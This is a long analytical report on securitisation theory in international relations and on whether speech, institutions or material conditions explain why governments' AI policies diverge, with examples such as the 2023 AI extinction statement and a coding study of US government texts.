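# Does securitisation theory explain why AI policies differ, or are material conditions needed?

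## What does securitisation theory say?

Securitisation theory is a theory in international relations about how a problem becomes a matter of security. Its main claim is that this happens when someone with authority presents the problem as a threat to survival and the people whose agreement counts accept this, so no problem is a security matter by nature. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and other researchers at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute developed the theory from the late 1980s on, and later writers call them the Copenhagen School.

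AI policy is a new test of the theory, because governments in Europe, North America and Asia have heard much the same warnings about advanced AI, including warnings of human extinction, but have adopted different policies. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, convened an international summit on existential risks from AI in 2023. The California legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, aimed largely at the same risks. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophy paper, cites both as signs that the concern had reached policy. But the summit produced no binding commitments, and California's governor vetoed the bill in 2024, the same year the EU adopted a binding AI Act.

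*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares the United States, the EU and China, describes a paradox of "rhetorical convergence and operational fragmentation", in which officials talk about AI in similar ways but govern it differently. The paper argues that securitisation theory explains well how AI got onto the security agenda but offers little insight into what each system of government then did. This claim is a premise of the paper's framework, so it still needs testing. If it is right, part of the explanation for the policy differences lies outside speech, in the institutions that received the warnings or in material facts such as who has the chips.

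### From actor to extraordinary measures

Security studies began with a focus on the military. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a survey of the theory, quotes Stephen Walt's definition of the field as the study of the threat, use and control of military force. On that view, a threat is an objective fact for the analyst to assess. By the 1990s, many scholars wanted to treat poverty, human rights and the environment as security issues too. Wæver, in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), doubted that this was always helpful. He argued that the word "security" makes people think of a state defending itself, and that thinking of an issue this way does not always benefit it.

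*Security* (1998), by Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, sets out the full model. It treats security as a particular type of politics that can occur in almost any area, and offers a method for distinguishing it from ordinary political attention. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an introduction to the theory, describes the three categories behind this method. A non-political issue gets no attention from government. A political issue gets decisions, budgets and public argument under the normal rules. A securitised issue is handled outside those rules. Issues can move between categories over time, and the number of deaths an issue causes does not determine its category. Traffic kills many more people each year than terrorism does, yet since September 2001 governments have used terrorism to justify mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights.

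An issue reaches that last category in steps. In the first step, a person or body called the *securitising actor* makes the claim. This is usually a minister, a government or another member of a political, military or economic elite, because audiences tend to believe such people.

The actor claims that something threatens survival, not just that it would cause harm, even great harm. Wæver's test is whether the development could undercut a state's political order and so change the premises for all other questions, in which case it has to be addressed before them. An invasion meets this test, unlike an ordinary recession.

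The claim also picks out a *referent object*, the thing that the actor says is in danger and that has a legitimate claim to survive. This is often the state, but it can also be an industry, a nation, a religious community, the climate or a single species. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory*, a textbook introduction, summarises the idea as "Security for whom?", and the answer matters a good deal for AI. If the nation is in danger from a rival's AI, the obvious response is to build faster than the rival, but that may be the worst response if humanity is in danger from AI as such.

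The next element is the *audience*, the people who must accept the claim. It may be the general public or a much smaller circle of politicians and officials. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), which applies the theory to artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most intellectual work that people do), includes legislatures among the possible audiences. In its account, an audience must both accept that the threat exists and tolerate an extraordinary response to it.

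The last element is *extraordinary measures*, which much of the literature calls emergency measures. These are steps that ordinary political rules would not allow, or that bypass ordinary procedure. The usual examples are war, special powers and the suspension of civil rights. The form these measures take depends on the claim. Presenting foreign tariffs as a mortal threat helps justify a different response from presenting a foreign army as one.

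### Security as a speech act

Wæver took the theory's mechanism from J. L. Austin, a philosopher of language at Oxford. Austin had noticed that people use some sentences to do things rather than to describe something. His best-known example is "I do" at a wedding. Saying these words, in the right ceremony and in front of the right official, is part of making the marriage. Austin called such utterances performative, and his term for the general idea, the *speech act*, is still used.

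Stritzel (2007), in *Towards a Theory of Securitization*, uses Austin's terms to distinguish performative utterances, which have "felicity conditions", from descriptions, which have truth conditions. Saying "I do" at a wedding, for example, does not work if one of the couple is already married, but it makes little sense to ask whether the words are true. Wæver applied this idea to politics. When a representative of the state calls a development a security matter, that person claims a special right to use whatever means will block it. If the claim works, Stritzel adds, the audience tolerates breaches of rules that it would otherwise expect the government to obey.

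The theorist sets aside whether the threat is real and asks what claiming it achieves. This is useful in a field where experts disagree about the threat, though it can look perverse. For instance, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* challenges recent versions of the argument that AI agents would tend to seek power, which is one of the two main arguments for existential risk from AI. If the challenge succeeds, it might make the next minister harder to persuade, but it would not undo what an already persuaded minister had gained by making the claim.

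In the 1995 chapter, Wæver writes that the speech act is "more than just a word", because the speaker must also have the means to stop the threat. Against a foreign army, this means adequate military strength, which he calls necessary but not sufficient. Against unrest at home, it means a strong enough apparatus of repression, a leading group united enough to use it, and enough legitimacy to avoid provoking wider opposition. Critics have still argued that the theory gives speech too much weight.

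### Moves, acceptance and facilitating conditions

A claim that something threatens survival is only a *securitising move*. According to the 1998 book, quoted in *‘Securitization’ revisited*, "the issue is securitized only if and when the audience accepts it as such". Three years earlier, Wæver had written that a security problem is by definition whatever elites declare to be one. Most people now use the theory's name to mean the later version, which is more useful here because it allows for warnings that the audience rejects.

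The book's standard for acceptance is fairly low. The claim needs enough "resonance" to give the actor a platform for legitimising extraordinary measures, but nobody has to have taken those measures yet. If a government accepts a warning and does nothing unusual, this would therefore still count as successful securitisation.

This makes the theory awkward to test against policy. *‘Securitization’ revisited* reports that Jackson's study of the trafficking of people and drugs in post-Soviet Central Asia took a change of policy as the indicator that securitisation had happened. The survey criticises this indicator as unclear because policies change by degrees. The problem is worse when comparing AI policies, because if a new policy is the evidence that securitisation occurred, securitisation cannot also explain that policy. Evidence of acceptance has to come from other sources, such as parliamentary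 debates, official threat assessments or opinion polls.

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde named three *facilitating conditions* that make a move more likely to succeed, and Stritzel reproduces them from the book:

1. The wording follows the "grammar of security". Wæver elsewhere identifies its marks as survival, priority of action and urgency.
2. The speaker holds a position of authority in relation to the audience, so that the audience is likely to accept the claim.
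3. The alleged threat has features that help or hinder the move.

The condition about features of the threat already includes material facts in the model. A warning of invasion is easier to accept when the neighbour has tanks at the border, and the tanks are there whatever anyone says about them. So a finding that chips or accidents influenced AI policy would not refute the Copenhagen School, because it would only show that one of the School's own conditions mattered. The conditions are not weighted, however, so an analyst cannot use them to judge whether an impressive speaker can make up for a weak threat, or whether a visible threat needs a speaker at all. Stritzel thinks the conditions fit badly with the idea that the utterance itself is the act, and regards them as the core of a different theory that starts from context.

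*High vs. Low AGI* argues that claims about an abstract threat from AI meet little resistance when people have no direct experience to set against them, and that rivalry between states makes audiences even more willing to accept them. One might instead expect people to be harder to convince of a threat that nobody has yet seen. The paper's argument is a prediction from the theory, and experience could show it to be wrong.

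Wæver also pointed out that environmental damage is mostly unintended, whereas the field of security developed around contests of will between states. He counted this as a reason not to treat the environment as a security issue. A rival state that uses AI as a weapon fits the older pattern well, but a company that accidentally loses control of a system does not. A system that pursues its own goals falls somewhere between the two, and Wæver's 1995 chapter does not address that case.

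### Macrosecuritisation, riskification and desecuritisation

*Macrosecuritisation* is securitisation with a referent object larger than a state, which for AI is usually humanity. Wæver left little room for this in his 1995 chapter, where he wrote that the concept of security refers to the state. In *Macrosecuritization and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) acknowledged that the theory had dealt mainly with a "middle level" of world politics, where states and similar groups form friendships and enmities with one another. They introduced macrosecuritisation to analyse what happens above that level. One example is a warning that nuclear war would end civilisation on every side. No single government speaks for humanity as a minister speaks for a nation, so such a warning has a much less definite audience.

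*Riskification* means presenting an issue as a risk to manage with precautions rather than a direct threat that calls for emergency action. Olaf Corry proposed the term in a 2012 article on the politics of climate change. An actor who riskifies an issue points to the conditions that make harm possible, while one who securitises it points to the thing that will do the harm, such as an enemy. The fitting response to a risk is long-term and includes monitoring, safety margins and better capacity to cope. Much writing on AI, including writing about extinction, uses the language of risk, so an analyst who counts every mention of danger as securitisation will greatly overcount it.

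*Desecuritisation* is the return of an issue from security treatment to ordinary politics. Wæver describes it, in Egbert Jahn's phrase, as turning threats into challenges. His main case is détente, the easing of East-West relations in Cold War Europe. Western governments tried to reassure the communist regimes enough that they would stop treating every contact across the border as a danger to the system. In 1989 desecuritisation came suddenly, when the regimes' own elites had lost faith, nobody called for order, and appeals to security stopped working. Wæver thought scholars had neglected desecuritisation, and suspected that it would do more good than securitising new problems.

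### Institutions, material conditions and policy outcomes

To judge how much the theory explains, we need to compare it with two other possible explanations, institutions and material conditions. *Institutions* are the legal powers, agencies, procedures and regulatory habits that exist before anyone warns of a threat. *Material conditions* are facts that hold whatever anyone says about them: who has chips, firms, money and military power, and what AI systems do.

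Institutions and material conditions are both in place before anyone gives a speech, and both vary from country to country, but they lead to different expectations. Imagine a jurisdiction with a long tradition of product-safety law and hardly any frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. It might pass a strict AI law because its regulators followed their usual approach, or because the cost would fall on foreign firms. If institutions explain the law, it should survive the rise of a large domestic AI industry, but if material conditions explain it, it should start to weaken once there are local firms to protect. An analyst who treats both factors as "context" cannot tell these explanations apart. Wæver's remarks on means combine the two factors in this way, since they cover both the strength of an army, which is a material condition, and the legitimacy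 to use force at home, which depends largely on institutions.

The line between policy outcomes and material conditions shifts over time. An export ban is a legal act, but within a few years it may change which countries hold advanced chips. A practical rule is to assess material conditions as they stand when the warning is given. The ban then counts as an outcome when a government adopts it, and the resulting shortage counts as a material condition for what follows.

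In this report, *policy outcome* means what a government adopts, judged on three points: whether it binds, what it covers, and how far it departs from ordinary regulation. The labels "strict" and "lax" don't separate these points. SB 1047 would have bound developers, but it covered only the largest models. Although its supporters warned of catastrophe, it was ordinary legislation, which passed by a vote and was then vetoed. Sunak's summit had a wide subject but no binding force, and it was normal diplomacy. *High vs. Low AGI* considers the possibility that a government moves advanced AI research into classified programmes. That would be a large departure from ordinary regulation even if the government passed no new law. Only the third point bears directly on securitisation, because routine politics can also produce a binding law with wide coverage.

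### An example: the extinction statement of May 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The securitising actors were its signatories, who included leading AI researchers and the heads of several frontier developers. Few held public office. They could not claim special powers for themselves, as Wæver's state representative does, and could only urge others to act.

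The statement was an attempt at macrosecuritisation, because it framed the issue as existential, by referring to human extinction, and its referent object was humanity. However, "risk" is the language of riskification, and while the comparison with nuclear war suggests a security threat, the comparison with pandemics suggests public health as much as defence. The statement named no audience, though a "global priority" would need governments at least. It asked for no particular measures, extraordinary or otherwise.

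The facilitating conditions were mixed. The wording covered survival and priority but included no deadline, so urgency was weak. The signatories had high scientific standing, but some of them ran companies that were building the technology, which a listener could take as a sign of inside knowledge or as a conflict of interest. The features of the threat gave the claim little support, because no AI system had caused anything near a catastrophe and the signatories could point to nothing as plainly threatening as tanks at a border.

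The statement reached governments with very different institutions and material conditions. The United States had frontier developers and advanced chips within its jurisdiction, and the EU was already negotiating a draft AI law. Any policy either adopted afterwards should be judged on the three points. A later return to treating AI as an ordinary matter of industry and regulation would count as desecuritisation only if someone had first accepted the claim. The statement was certainly a securitising move, but whether it succeeded depends on the audience. Showing that it succeeded with a given audience requires evidence that this audience accepted AI as a threat to survival, not just that a new policy followed.

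## Can words alone change policy?

Security scholars disagree about how much a warning can do on its own. On a strong reading of Wæver's early work, a minister makes something a security matter by calling it one. Critics reply that this works only when the audience, the speaker's position and the wider situation are right, and some think the most important decisions involve no speeches at all. Officials talk about AI in similar ways but govern it differently, which is hard to explain if words alone determine policy. Most defenders of the speech act, however, make a more qualified claim.

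### The strong reading

In his edited volume *Securitization Theory*, Balzacq (2011) describes the strong reading as a belief in the "social magic" of language. On this reading, the act of saying "security" is enough to turn an issue into a threat. It works like Austin's example of a wedding, where the registrar does not have to persuade the guests that the couple are well matched.

The view also draws on two philosophers, Jacques Derrida and Judith Butler. Butler argued that speech can create the authority it seems to depend on. For example, a junior officer might announce on the radio, with no right to do so, that the army has taken the capital. If soldiers and civil servants then obey him, the broadcast has given him authority he did not have before. Stritzel traces this idea through Wæver's writing, up to the claim in the 1998 book that a speech act can "establish meaning that is not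 already in the context".

Wæver had a political reason for holding this view. In *Securitization as a context-changing speech act*, a recent defence of the view, Vuori (2025) explains that Wæver took from Hannah Arendt the idea that something new and undetermined can happen in politics. If circumstances fully explained each speech and its result, nobody would be responsible for having called migrants or a rival state a threat. The critics also care about responsibility. Balzacq argues that people who define a threat are accountable for doing so, and that context strongly influences speakers without determining what they do. A minister under pressure is still answerable for what she says, so holding leaders responsible doesn't require the strong reading.

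### Ceremony or persuasion?

Balzacq (2005) argued that a theory built on speech acts is a poor guide to how security works in practice. One reason was that speech act theory has a "rule of sincerity", which requires people to mean the promises they make, but politicians often warn of threats they do not believe in, and the warnings can succeed anyway. Another was that the theory gives the word "security" power without accounting for the circumstances in which officials act. He pointed out that a typhoon is the same storm whatever anyone calls it, and that some dangers could wreck a community that had never talked about them.

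The point about sincerity is weaker than it looks. Austin distinguished acts that misfire, such as the wedding of someone already married, from acts that the speaker abuses, such as an insincere promise. The insincere speaker has still promised, which is why we can blame him for breaking his word. Similarly, a minister who exaggerates a threat may still have claimed special powers.

The typhoon is a harder case for the theory. Defenders can answer that the theory is about how a community comes to treat something as a threat, not whether it will do harm. That answer is coherent, but it leaves out the obvious point that governments sometimes act because something has happened to them.

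Balzacq instead treats securitisation as persuasion. A speaker uses metaphors, emotions, stereotypes, silence and even lies to win over an audience. Whether this works depends on the audience's outlook, the circumstances, and how much power the speaker and listener each have. The audience matters more here than in the ceremony model, where it is mostly a passive recipient. Balzacq thinks researchers have to find out in each case who the audience was. In support, he cites the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who wrote that words have an "almost magical power". Balzacq complains that commentators tend to drop the "almost". For Bourdieu, the power came from people's belief that the words and the speaker were legitimate.

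Vuori answers with another of Austin's distinctions. Someone who says "the ice is thin" warns a skater, which Austin called an illocutionary act, and may also frighten the skater off the pond, which he called a perlocutionary act. If the skater understands the warning but skates on, the warning is still complete. Vuori thinks that sociological writers such as Balzacq risk confusing the two kinds of act. A securitising move may stir an audience's emotions, but it may also change the rights and duties attached to an issue, such as who is entitled to decide about it. The two also require different methods, because a researcher can tell from the words alone that someone has made a securitising move but needs other evidence to know how it affected the audience.

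This is a good defence of studying speech acts, but accepting it means giving up most of what matters for explaining policy. A new law comes after a speech and depends on other people's decisions. If the effects of a speech on its audience need separate evidence, its effects on legislation do too.

### One theory or two

Stritzel argues that the 1998 book contains two theories. In the one he calls internalist, the act of speaking brings about securitisation and creates its own authority. In the one he calls externalist, speakers and words get their force from the society around them. He finds both on a single page, where the book describes securitisation as a process of building a shared understanding but also calls the utterance itself the act. It is hard to apply both views to the same event. If the utterance is the act, securitisation is complete when the speaker stops talking, and the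 audience only witnesses it. But an utterance that is one step in a process may not lead to securitisation.

The book also gives two accounts of who has the power to decide. It makes the audience the judge of every claim, but it also says some speakers have the power to define security because of their position. The more a speaker's position matters, the less the audience decides. Stritzel asks what role is left for the audience when the speaker is a dictator. He adds that long-standing power relations may stop people from making a securitising move at all. A researcher who collects speeches will miss these cases because nobody spoke.

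Stritzel's own framework has three layers: the text, the context in which people hear it, and the position of those who promote it. He illustrates it with the securitisation of organised crime in the United States, which gathered pace between the early 1950s and the late 1960s. Hollywood had already made the gangster suit, the Thompson gun and Al Capone familiar, and an older moral tradition portrayed New York and Chicago as places of decadence. When officials warned of a crime conspiracy, the public could therefore already picture one. The main actor, the Federal Bureau of Narcotics, made few of the public speeches and for a long time worked in the background, where it influenced what information reached others. As an illustration, the case cannot show how much each layer contributed, but it does show that the speeches were only a small part of the story.

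Vuori denies that the original theory is inconsistent. He thinks the confusion comes from mixing up felicity conditions with facilitating conditions, and suggests calling the latter "factors". Austin's felicity conditions require an accepted procedure with a conventional effect, which the right people must carry out correctly and completely in the right circumstances. They also require suitable thoughts and intentions. Facilitating factors only help or hinder a securitising move.

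The distinction shows where the ceremony model fits best. The first condition on Austin's list is an accepted procedure. A US president who declares a national emergency has one, because statutes attach specific powers to a declaration made in the proper form. A prime minister who tells a conference that AI could end humanity does not. Her statement gives her no new legal powers, and she still has to persuade people. Words come closest to working by themselves where legislators have already given them legal force, so even then they depend on institutions.

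McDonald (2008), in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, grants that the Copenhagen School mentions context and audiences, but thinks it says so little about them that they end up outside the framework. The School holds that an audience must back up a claim, but does not explain what this backing consists of, how to recognise it, or what follows when it is missing. His example is Tony Blair's case against Saddam Hussein's weapons programme before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Depending on how one reads the theory, securitisation happened when Blair described the threat in public, when Parliament voted to deploy troops, or when the invasion began. These readings attribute the decisive step to different actors, so a researcher who wants to know what caused the war has to choose between them first.

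McDonald also objects to the search for a single moment when an issue becomes a security issue. The change can take years, and images can contribute to it. He cites the argument that television pictures of the World Trade Center were central to how Americans came to see the threat after September 2001. The people who broadcast those pictures were not obviously asking for emergency powers, so they fit poorly into a theory about strategic speakers.

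Vuori replies that a general theory cannot list the features of every political system in advance, so researchers add them when they apply it. In Vuori's view, critics who want the context written into the model confuse a theory with its use. This is fair, but a theory should still help researchers decide which features to look for, and neither side has done much to make it do so. According to *‘Securitization’ revisited*, most accounts of context, including those of the sociological writers, sort it into types without working out which features explain why results vary between settings.

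### Security without speeches

Didier Bigo, a French political scientist, and others in the Paris School doubt that security issues begin with speeches. In their account, security is mostly the work of police officers, border guards and intelligence officers, whom Bigo calls "professional managers of unease". They decide every day whom to stop, what to record and which databases to connect. They also tend to extend their methods to new problems, so that migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking come to look like parts of a single problem. Once the police handle asylum with the tools they use against terrorism, it has become a security matter in practice, even if no minister has announced that asylum seekers endanger the nation.

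Thierry Balzacq's work on the EU's information systems follows this approach. He argued that shared databases helped create a field of security professionals, and that making the databases work together made security professionals of some officials who had not seen themselves that way. Jef Huysmans, also in this tradition, observed that networks and data systems often come before the political argument and shape it. This almost reverses the causal order in the strong reading, since the tool comes before the speech about the threat.

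The survey also describes Basaran's work on airport waiting zones, where states hold travellers who have not been admitted. She found that ordinary laws often create places like these, even though they look exceptional. An analyst judging how far an AI policy departs from normal regulation could therefore miss an important change by looking only for emergency powers. For example, a defence ministry could gradually become the main buyer and tester of AI systems under its existing procurement rules. Control over the technology would then have moved to a security body without any use of emergency powers.

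The approach has the advantage of not requiring evidence that an audience accepted anything, but it also removes the threshold that separated security from other government business. Vuori reports Wæver's complaint that treating securitisation purely as practice or process would mean charting every interaction between people, which would no longer be a theory. Research on European migration shows the difficulty. Bigo and Huysmans hold that Europe securitised migration. Boswell, however, found very few attempts in public debate to link migration with terrorism in the years after the attacks of September 2001, and Neal argued that the EU's border agency, Frontex, came out of a risk-based approach and not out of successful securitising moves. The survey attributes the disagreement to the different weight each scholar gives to speech and to practice, so whether Europe securitised migration depends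 partly on the definition chosen, when it should depend on the evidence.

In *The Politics and Governance of Non-Traditional Security*, Shahar Hameiri and Lee Jones (2013) argue that securitisation scholars say little about how governments manage an issue once it is on the security agenda, although the results differ widely between places. They offer a more material explanation, in which groups with different social and economic interests come into conflict, often over whether national, regional or local authorities should be in charge. They illustrate it with environmental security in Southeast Asia, where smoke from land-clearing fires in Indonesia has repeatedly spread to neighbouring countries. Governments in the region called the smoke a shared threat and signed a treaty on it in 2002. Indonesia, where plantation companies and their local allies gained from cheap land clearing, did not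 ratify the treaty until 2014.

One could reasonably argue that talk of a common threat helped to produce the treaty, and that argument partly shapes people's ideas about their interests. But neither point explains the twelve-year delay, during which the warnings continued. The case also combines a material condition, the companies' profits, with an institutional one, the powers of local officials. An explanation of AI policy needs to separate these two kinds of condition, and showing which mattered more in this case would require a comparison with places that had only one of them.

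### Constitutive and causal claims

Much of this disagreement arises because people are making two different kinds of claim. A constitutive claim is about what makes something the kind of thing it is, while a causal claim is about what brought something about. For example, the claim that wedding vows make two people married is constitutive, while the claim that marriage makes people live longer is causal. A study that found no effect on lifespan would not show that the couples were unmarried.

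The constitutive claim about security is that an issue counts as a security issue because someone has presented it as a threat to survival and an audience has accepted this. The causal claim is that the speech led to a policy the government would not otherwise have adopted. Testing the causal claim requires some idea of what would have happened without the speech, which usually means comparing cases.

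Wæver defends the constitutive claim. Heikki Patomäki, a Finnish scholar of international relations, had drawn the theory as a causal diagram in which certain conditions produce securitisation, which in turn produces effects, typically exceptional measures. According to Vuori, Wæver objected that this would make political change either the work of a single actor or the product of social forces, and that both accounts leave out politics. Vuori goes further and writes that securitisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a security policy. A government can act against a danger that nobody has securitised, or fail to act against one it has securitised itself.

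A post on Duck of Minerva, an international relations blog, argues that securitisation theory never caught on in North America partly because it describes a process but falls well short of a fully specified causal theory, and doesn't take proper account of how politicians contest each other's rhetoric. In the blog's *Securitization Forum*, another contributor replies that the theory was meant to explain a narrower event, which can be gradual, in which an issue gains security status and the rights and duties around it change. This answers the charge that securitisation is only another word for framing, but not the complaint that the theory's causal account is incomplete.

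Stefano Guzzini tried to find a position between the two in a 2011 article, *Securitization as a causal mechanism*. He argued that researchers who used the theory already relied on causal explanations, mostly without admitting it. *Re-interpreting the Copenhagen School of Security Studies*, a short summary from the Danish Institute for International Studies, reports that he treats securitisation as a mechanism, which is less than a general law but more than a description.

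A bank run is a simple example of a mechanism. A rumour leads depositors to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals make the bank fail. We can explain each step without claiming that every rumour ruins a bank, since the same rumour may have no effect where the government insures deposits.

On Guzzini's reading, similar warnings about AI could lead to different policies without refuting the theory. But a claim about a mechanism needs evidence for each step. An analyst who says a warning produced a law has to show who heard the warning, whose position changed, and how that change affected the vote or decision. A speech before the law and a reference to danger in the law's preamble are not enough, because drafters may add such language to a law they had already decided to pass.

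If a government restricted a technology for commercial reasons, and ministers only later described the technology as a threat to national survival, the causal claim is false in that case because the speeches came too late to produce the decision. The constitutive claim may still be true. If the audience accepted the speeches, they changed the restriction from a matter of trade policy into a matter of security, and opponents then had to argue about survival rather than prices. This new status could also affect later events, for instance by making the restriction harder to repeal.

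Evidence against the constitutive claim would have to show officials treating an issue as a security matter without any speech or audience acceptance, and the Paris School offers some examples. A defender can reply that these examples are not what securitisation means. But then the claim is a definition, and a definition cannot tell us anything new about what governments do.

The constitutive claim is therefore not enough to explain why AI policies differ. We can use it to determine whether the United States or the EU came to treat AI as a threat to survival. To explain why one of them passed a binding law, we need a causal account that weighs speech against everything else that might have produced the law.

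### Can the theory be wrong?

The Copenhagen School can easily answer most of its critics by saying that its three facilitating conditions already cover power, context and material facts. If one government passes a strict law after a warning and its neighbour does nothing after the same warning, the School can say that conditions were favourable in the first country and unfavourable in the second. As long as our only evidence about the conditions is what each government did, no result could count against the theory.

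Both camps face this problem. Vuori warns the sociological writers that context can become circular, because a researcher who chooses the relevant context after the event will tend to choose whatever the explanation needs. *‘Securitization’ revisited* similarly complains that without agreed criteria for audience acceptance, researchers will struggle to show that one explanation is better than another. It also notes that the literature has mostly studied successful cases. This makes the problem worse, since a condition present in every success may also be present in every failure.

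Wæver had a different worry, that the conditions could bring back the idea that threats are objective facts. Stritzel quotes him calling them a "highly sensitive" part of the theory for this reason. The third condition, about features of the alleged threat, reads as if material things had effects of their own. Wæver later explained that he meant things that people generally hold to be threatening. Under this reading, tanks at the border matter because people associate them with invasion, rather than because of what tanks can do.

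The later wording makes the theory falsifiable, an advantage Wæver may not have intended. If material facts help a securitising move only through what people believe about them, a fact that nobody regards as threatening should not affect whether the move succeeds. Under the broader wording, researchers can add any material fact to the list after it turns out to matter.

Two cases in the survey show how hard it can be to apply such a test. Eriksson asked why computers became a security issue in Sweden only in the late 1990s, when people had known from the beginning that computers were vulnerable. A fact that stays the same cannot by itself explain a change, and he traced the way Swedes framed the threat to ideas from the United States, which favours speech as the explanation. But there was presumably a material change too, because Swedish society would have depended on computers much more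 in the late 1990s than in the 1960s. Eriksson also counted an issue as securitised once it was on the political agenda, which is a much weaker standard than acceptance of a threat to survival.

The other case is avian flu in Vietnam and Indonesia, which Curley and Herington compared. Vietnam's central authorities presented the disease as a threat and met little resistance because the state was highly centralised. In Indonesia, power lay with many local administrations, which repeatedly frustrated the efforts of leaders in Jakarta. Whether securitisation theory explains this difference depends on what the Indonesian audience believed. If local officials and the public rejected the claim, Jakarta's move failed in the way the theory describes. If they accepted it but local administrations did not carry out the policy, acceptance was much the same in both countries and the difference was institutional.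 Calling centralisation a facilitating condition would count both countries as successes for the theory without establishing which of these happened.

E-International Relations' *The Absence of Methodology in Securitisation Theory* argues that the School's concept of security itself prevents a clear methodology. That seems too pessimistic, because we can say what the theory would have to rule out if we keep the two claims separate.

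| What a researcher might find | What it means for the constitutive claim | What it means for the causal claim |
|---|---|---|
| Audiences in two countries accept a warning to the same degree, but the policies differ | Nothing, because the issue has the same status in both | Speech and acceptance do not explain the difference |
| A government takes extraordinary measures although no audience accepted a threat to survival | Nothing, unless officials also treat the issue as a security matter | Acceptance was not necessary for the measures |
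| Officials give an issue security treatment by routine, and nobody has made a securitising move | The claim is wrong, or true only by definition | Speech did not cause the treatment |
| Warnings and acceptance stay the same, but policy changes after a material change | Nothing, because the status has not changed | Material conditions explain the change better |

A defender of the causal claim could rescue it from any of these findings by adding another condition. Vuori would call this normal, and he quotes Wæver's remark that a theory on its own never predicts or explains. They are right in one sense, since an astronomer cannot use Newton's laws to predict where Mars will be next month without the masses and positions of the planets. But she measures those before predicting, and she cannot simply choose new values if Mars turns up somewhere else.

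A similar test of securitisation theory would set the conditions before looking at the policy. A researcher would have to say how much standing the speaker had, which features of the threat people already feared, and how much weight each should carry. She would also have to include warnings that audiences ignored. If a respected speaker used the right words about a danger that people already feared, and the audience still rejected the warning, the theory's prediction would be wrong.

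## What has AI been said to threaten?

A test like this assumes that the audiences heard the same warning. That is doubtful for AI, because people who call it a threat disagree about what it endangers. Some say humanity, some say the United States, and others say hospitals, power grids and other services that run on software. They also want different remedies, a few of which are incompatible. If governments took up different claims, what was said about AI could explain more of the gap between their policies than it first seems to. But it would still be necessary to explain why each government took up the claim it did.

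### Threat, risk and ordinary politics

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, tried to sort these claims for the United States. They collected 25 "speech acts", their term for whole texts, from government bodies, from scientists and other experts, and from the press, mainly CNN and *The New York Times*. They marked passages with 30 codes, such as "regulation" and "adversary". They took the first codes from securitisation theory and added more after an initial reading. Then they counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

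They used the results to sort the texts into three "grammars", adapted from research on climate policy. The threat grammar is the Copenhagen School's model, and the risk grammar is close to Corry's riskification. In the third, ordinary politics, the issue is something to manage and trade off against other goods.

Suppose AI could help someone design a dangerous virus. An official using the threat grammar might name a hostile state and ask for military control of the best models. In the risk grammar, she might ask developers to test their models and DNA suppliers to screen their orders. In ordinary politics, she would weigh the cost of screening against the value of cheap medical research.

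Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells count the risk grammar as a form of securitisation. They therefore apply the term to many texts that the Copenhagen School would exclude because the texts do not claim that survival is at stake.

"Security" was the most common code, with 1,367 uses, followed by "risk" with 1,135. "Threat" had 383 and "adversary" 255. "Regulation" appeared together with "risk" 66 times and with "threat" only 7 times. "Risk" was about three times as common as "threat" overall, so chance would produce some of that gap, but the ratio of more than nine to one is much larger than chance would produce. "Adversary" appeared with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" once. American writers who discuss rules for AI seem to talk about risk, while those who discuss its military use are much more likely to have an opponent in mind.

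Only two of the 25 texts used the language of ordinary politics. One was a State Department text from September 2024, in which the researchers found no threatening opponent and nothing that needed protection. The researchers had searched government websites for documents that linked AI to national security, technological risks or emerging threats. This search excluded most ordinary politics, so the low count does not mean that American officials rarely discuss AI in ordinary terms.

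They mainly contrast President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor later repealed, with a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a body that advised the president and Congress. "Regulation" made up 20.32% of the codings in the order and 3.34% in the commission's report. For "militarization" the figures were 1.60% and 10.67%. The researchers also counted 696 references to China by the commission. In a 2020 report by the Congressional Research Service, 43.7% of the codings were under "militarization".

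Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think the mandates of these bodies largely explain the difference. Defence and security bodies look for adversaries, while the White House has to run a government. They also consider whether the president made the difference, since most of the threat-based texts date from Donald Trump's first term and more of the risk-based ones from Biden's. They call this inconclusive, partly because Trump's 2020 order on the use of AI by federal agencies mostly used the language of risk. Comparing Biden's order with the commission's report can't settle the matter, because the two texts differ in mandate, president and date, and ChatGPT came out in the four years between them.

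The documents are also of very different kinds, so the percentages partly reflect what each document was for. An executive order instructs agencies, so it is bound to contain a lot about regulation, and a Congressional Research Service report titled *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* would be expected to discuss the military. The corpus is small, the researchers chose it themselves, and they do not report whether a second person would have coded the passages the same way. They also work for an organisation concerned with global catastrophic risks, and they recommend the risk grammar over the threat grammar as a basis for policy.

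The study's main limitations are that it covers only one country and does not measure how any text affected policy. It therefore cannot show that risk talk produces regulation or that threat talk produces military spending, but it gives good evidence that the American government was making at least two different claims about AI. If mandates shape what officials say, speech and institutions are not wholly separate explanations, because an institution may have influenced the warning before any audience heard it.

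### Humanity as the thing in danger

Most of the scientists and experts in the corpus named humanity as the referent object. They include the signatories of the 2023 extinction statement and of the statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells treat both as macrosecuritisation. They place the extinction statement in the threat category because its signatories warn of extinction, call for urgent action and list AI alongside nuclear war. The IDAIS statements go in the risk category because the scientists want governments to manage AI without extraordinary measures.

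The extinction statement fits the threat grammar less well than this suggests, because it refers to risk and sets no deadline. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, compared AI with nuclear weapons mainly to argue for cooperation. He said that countries had worked together to reduce the risk of nuclear war and AI needed the same level of effort. He also argued for precaution, wanting guardrails and institutions in place early so that AI's dangers would not catch people off guard as COVID-19 had. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post announcing the statement, the organisers hoped to make the subject respectable and open up discussion of it.

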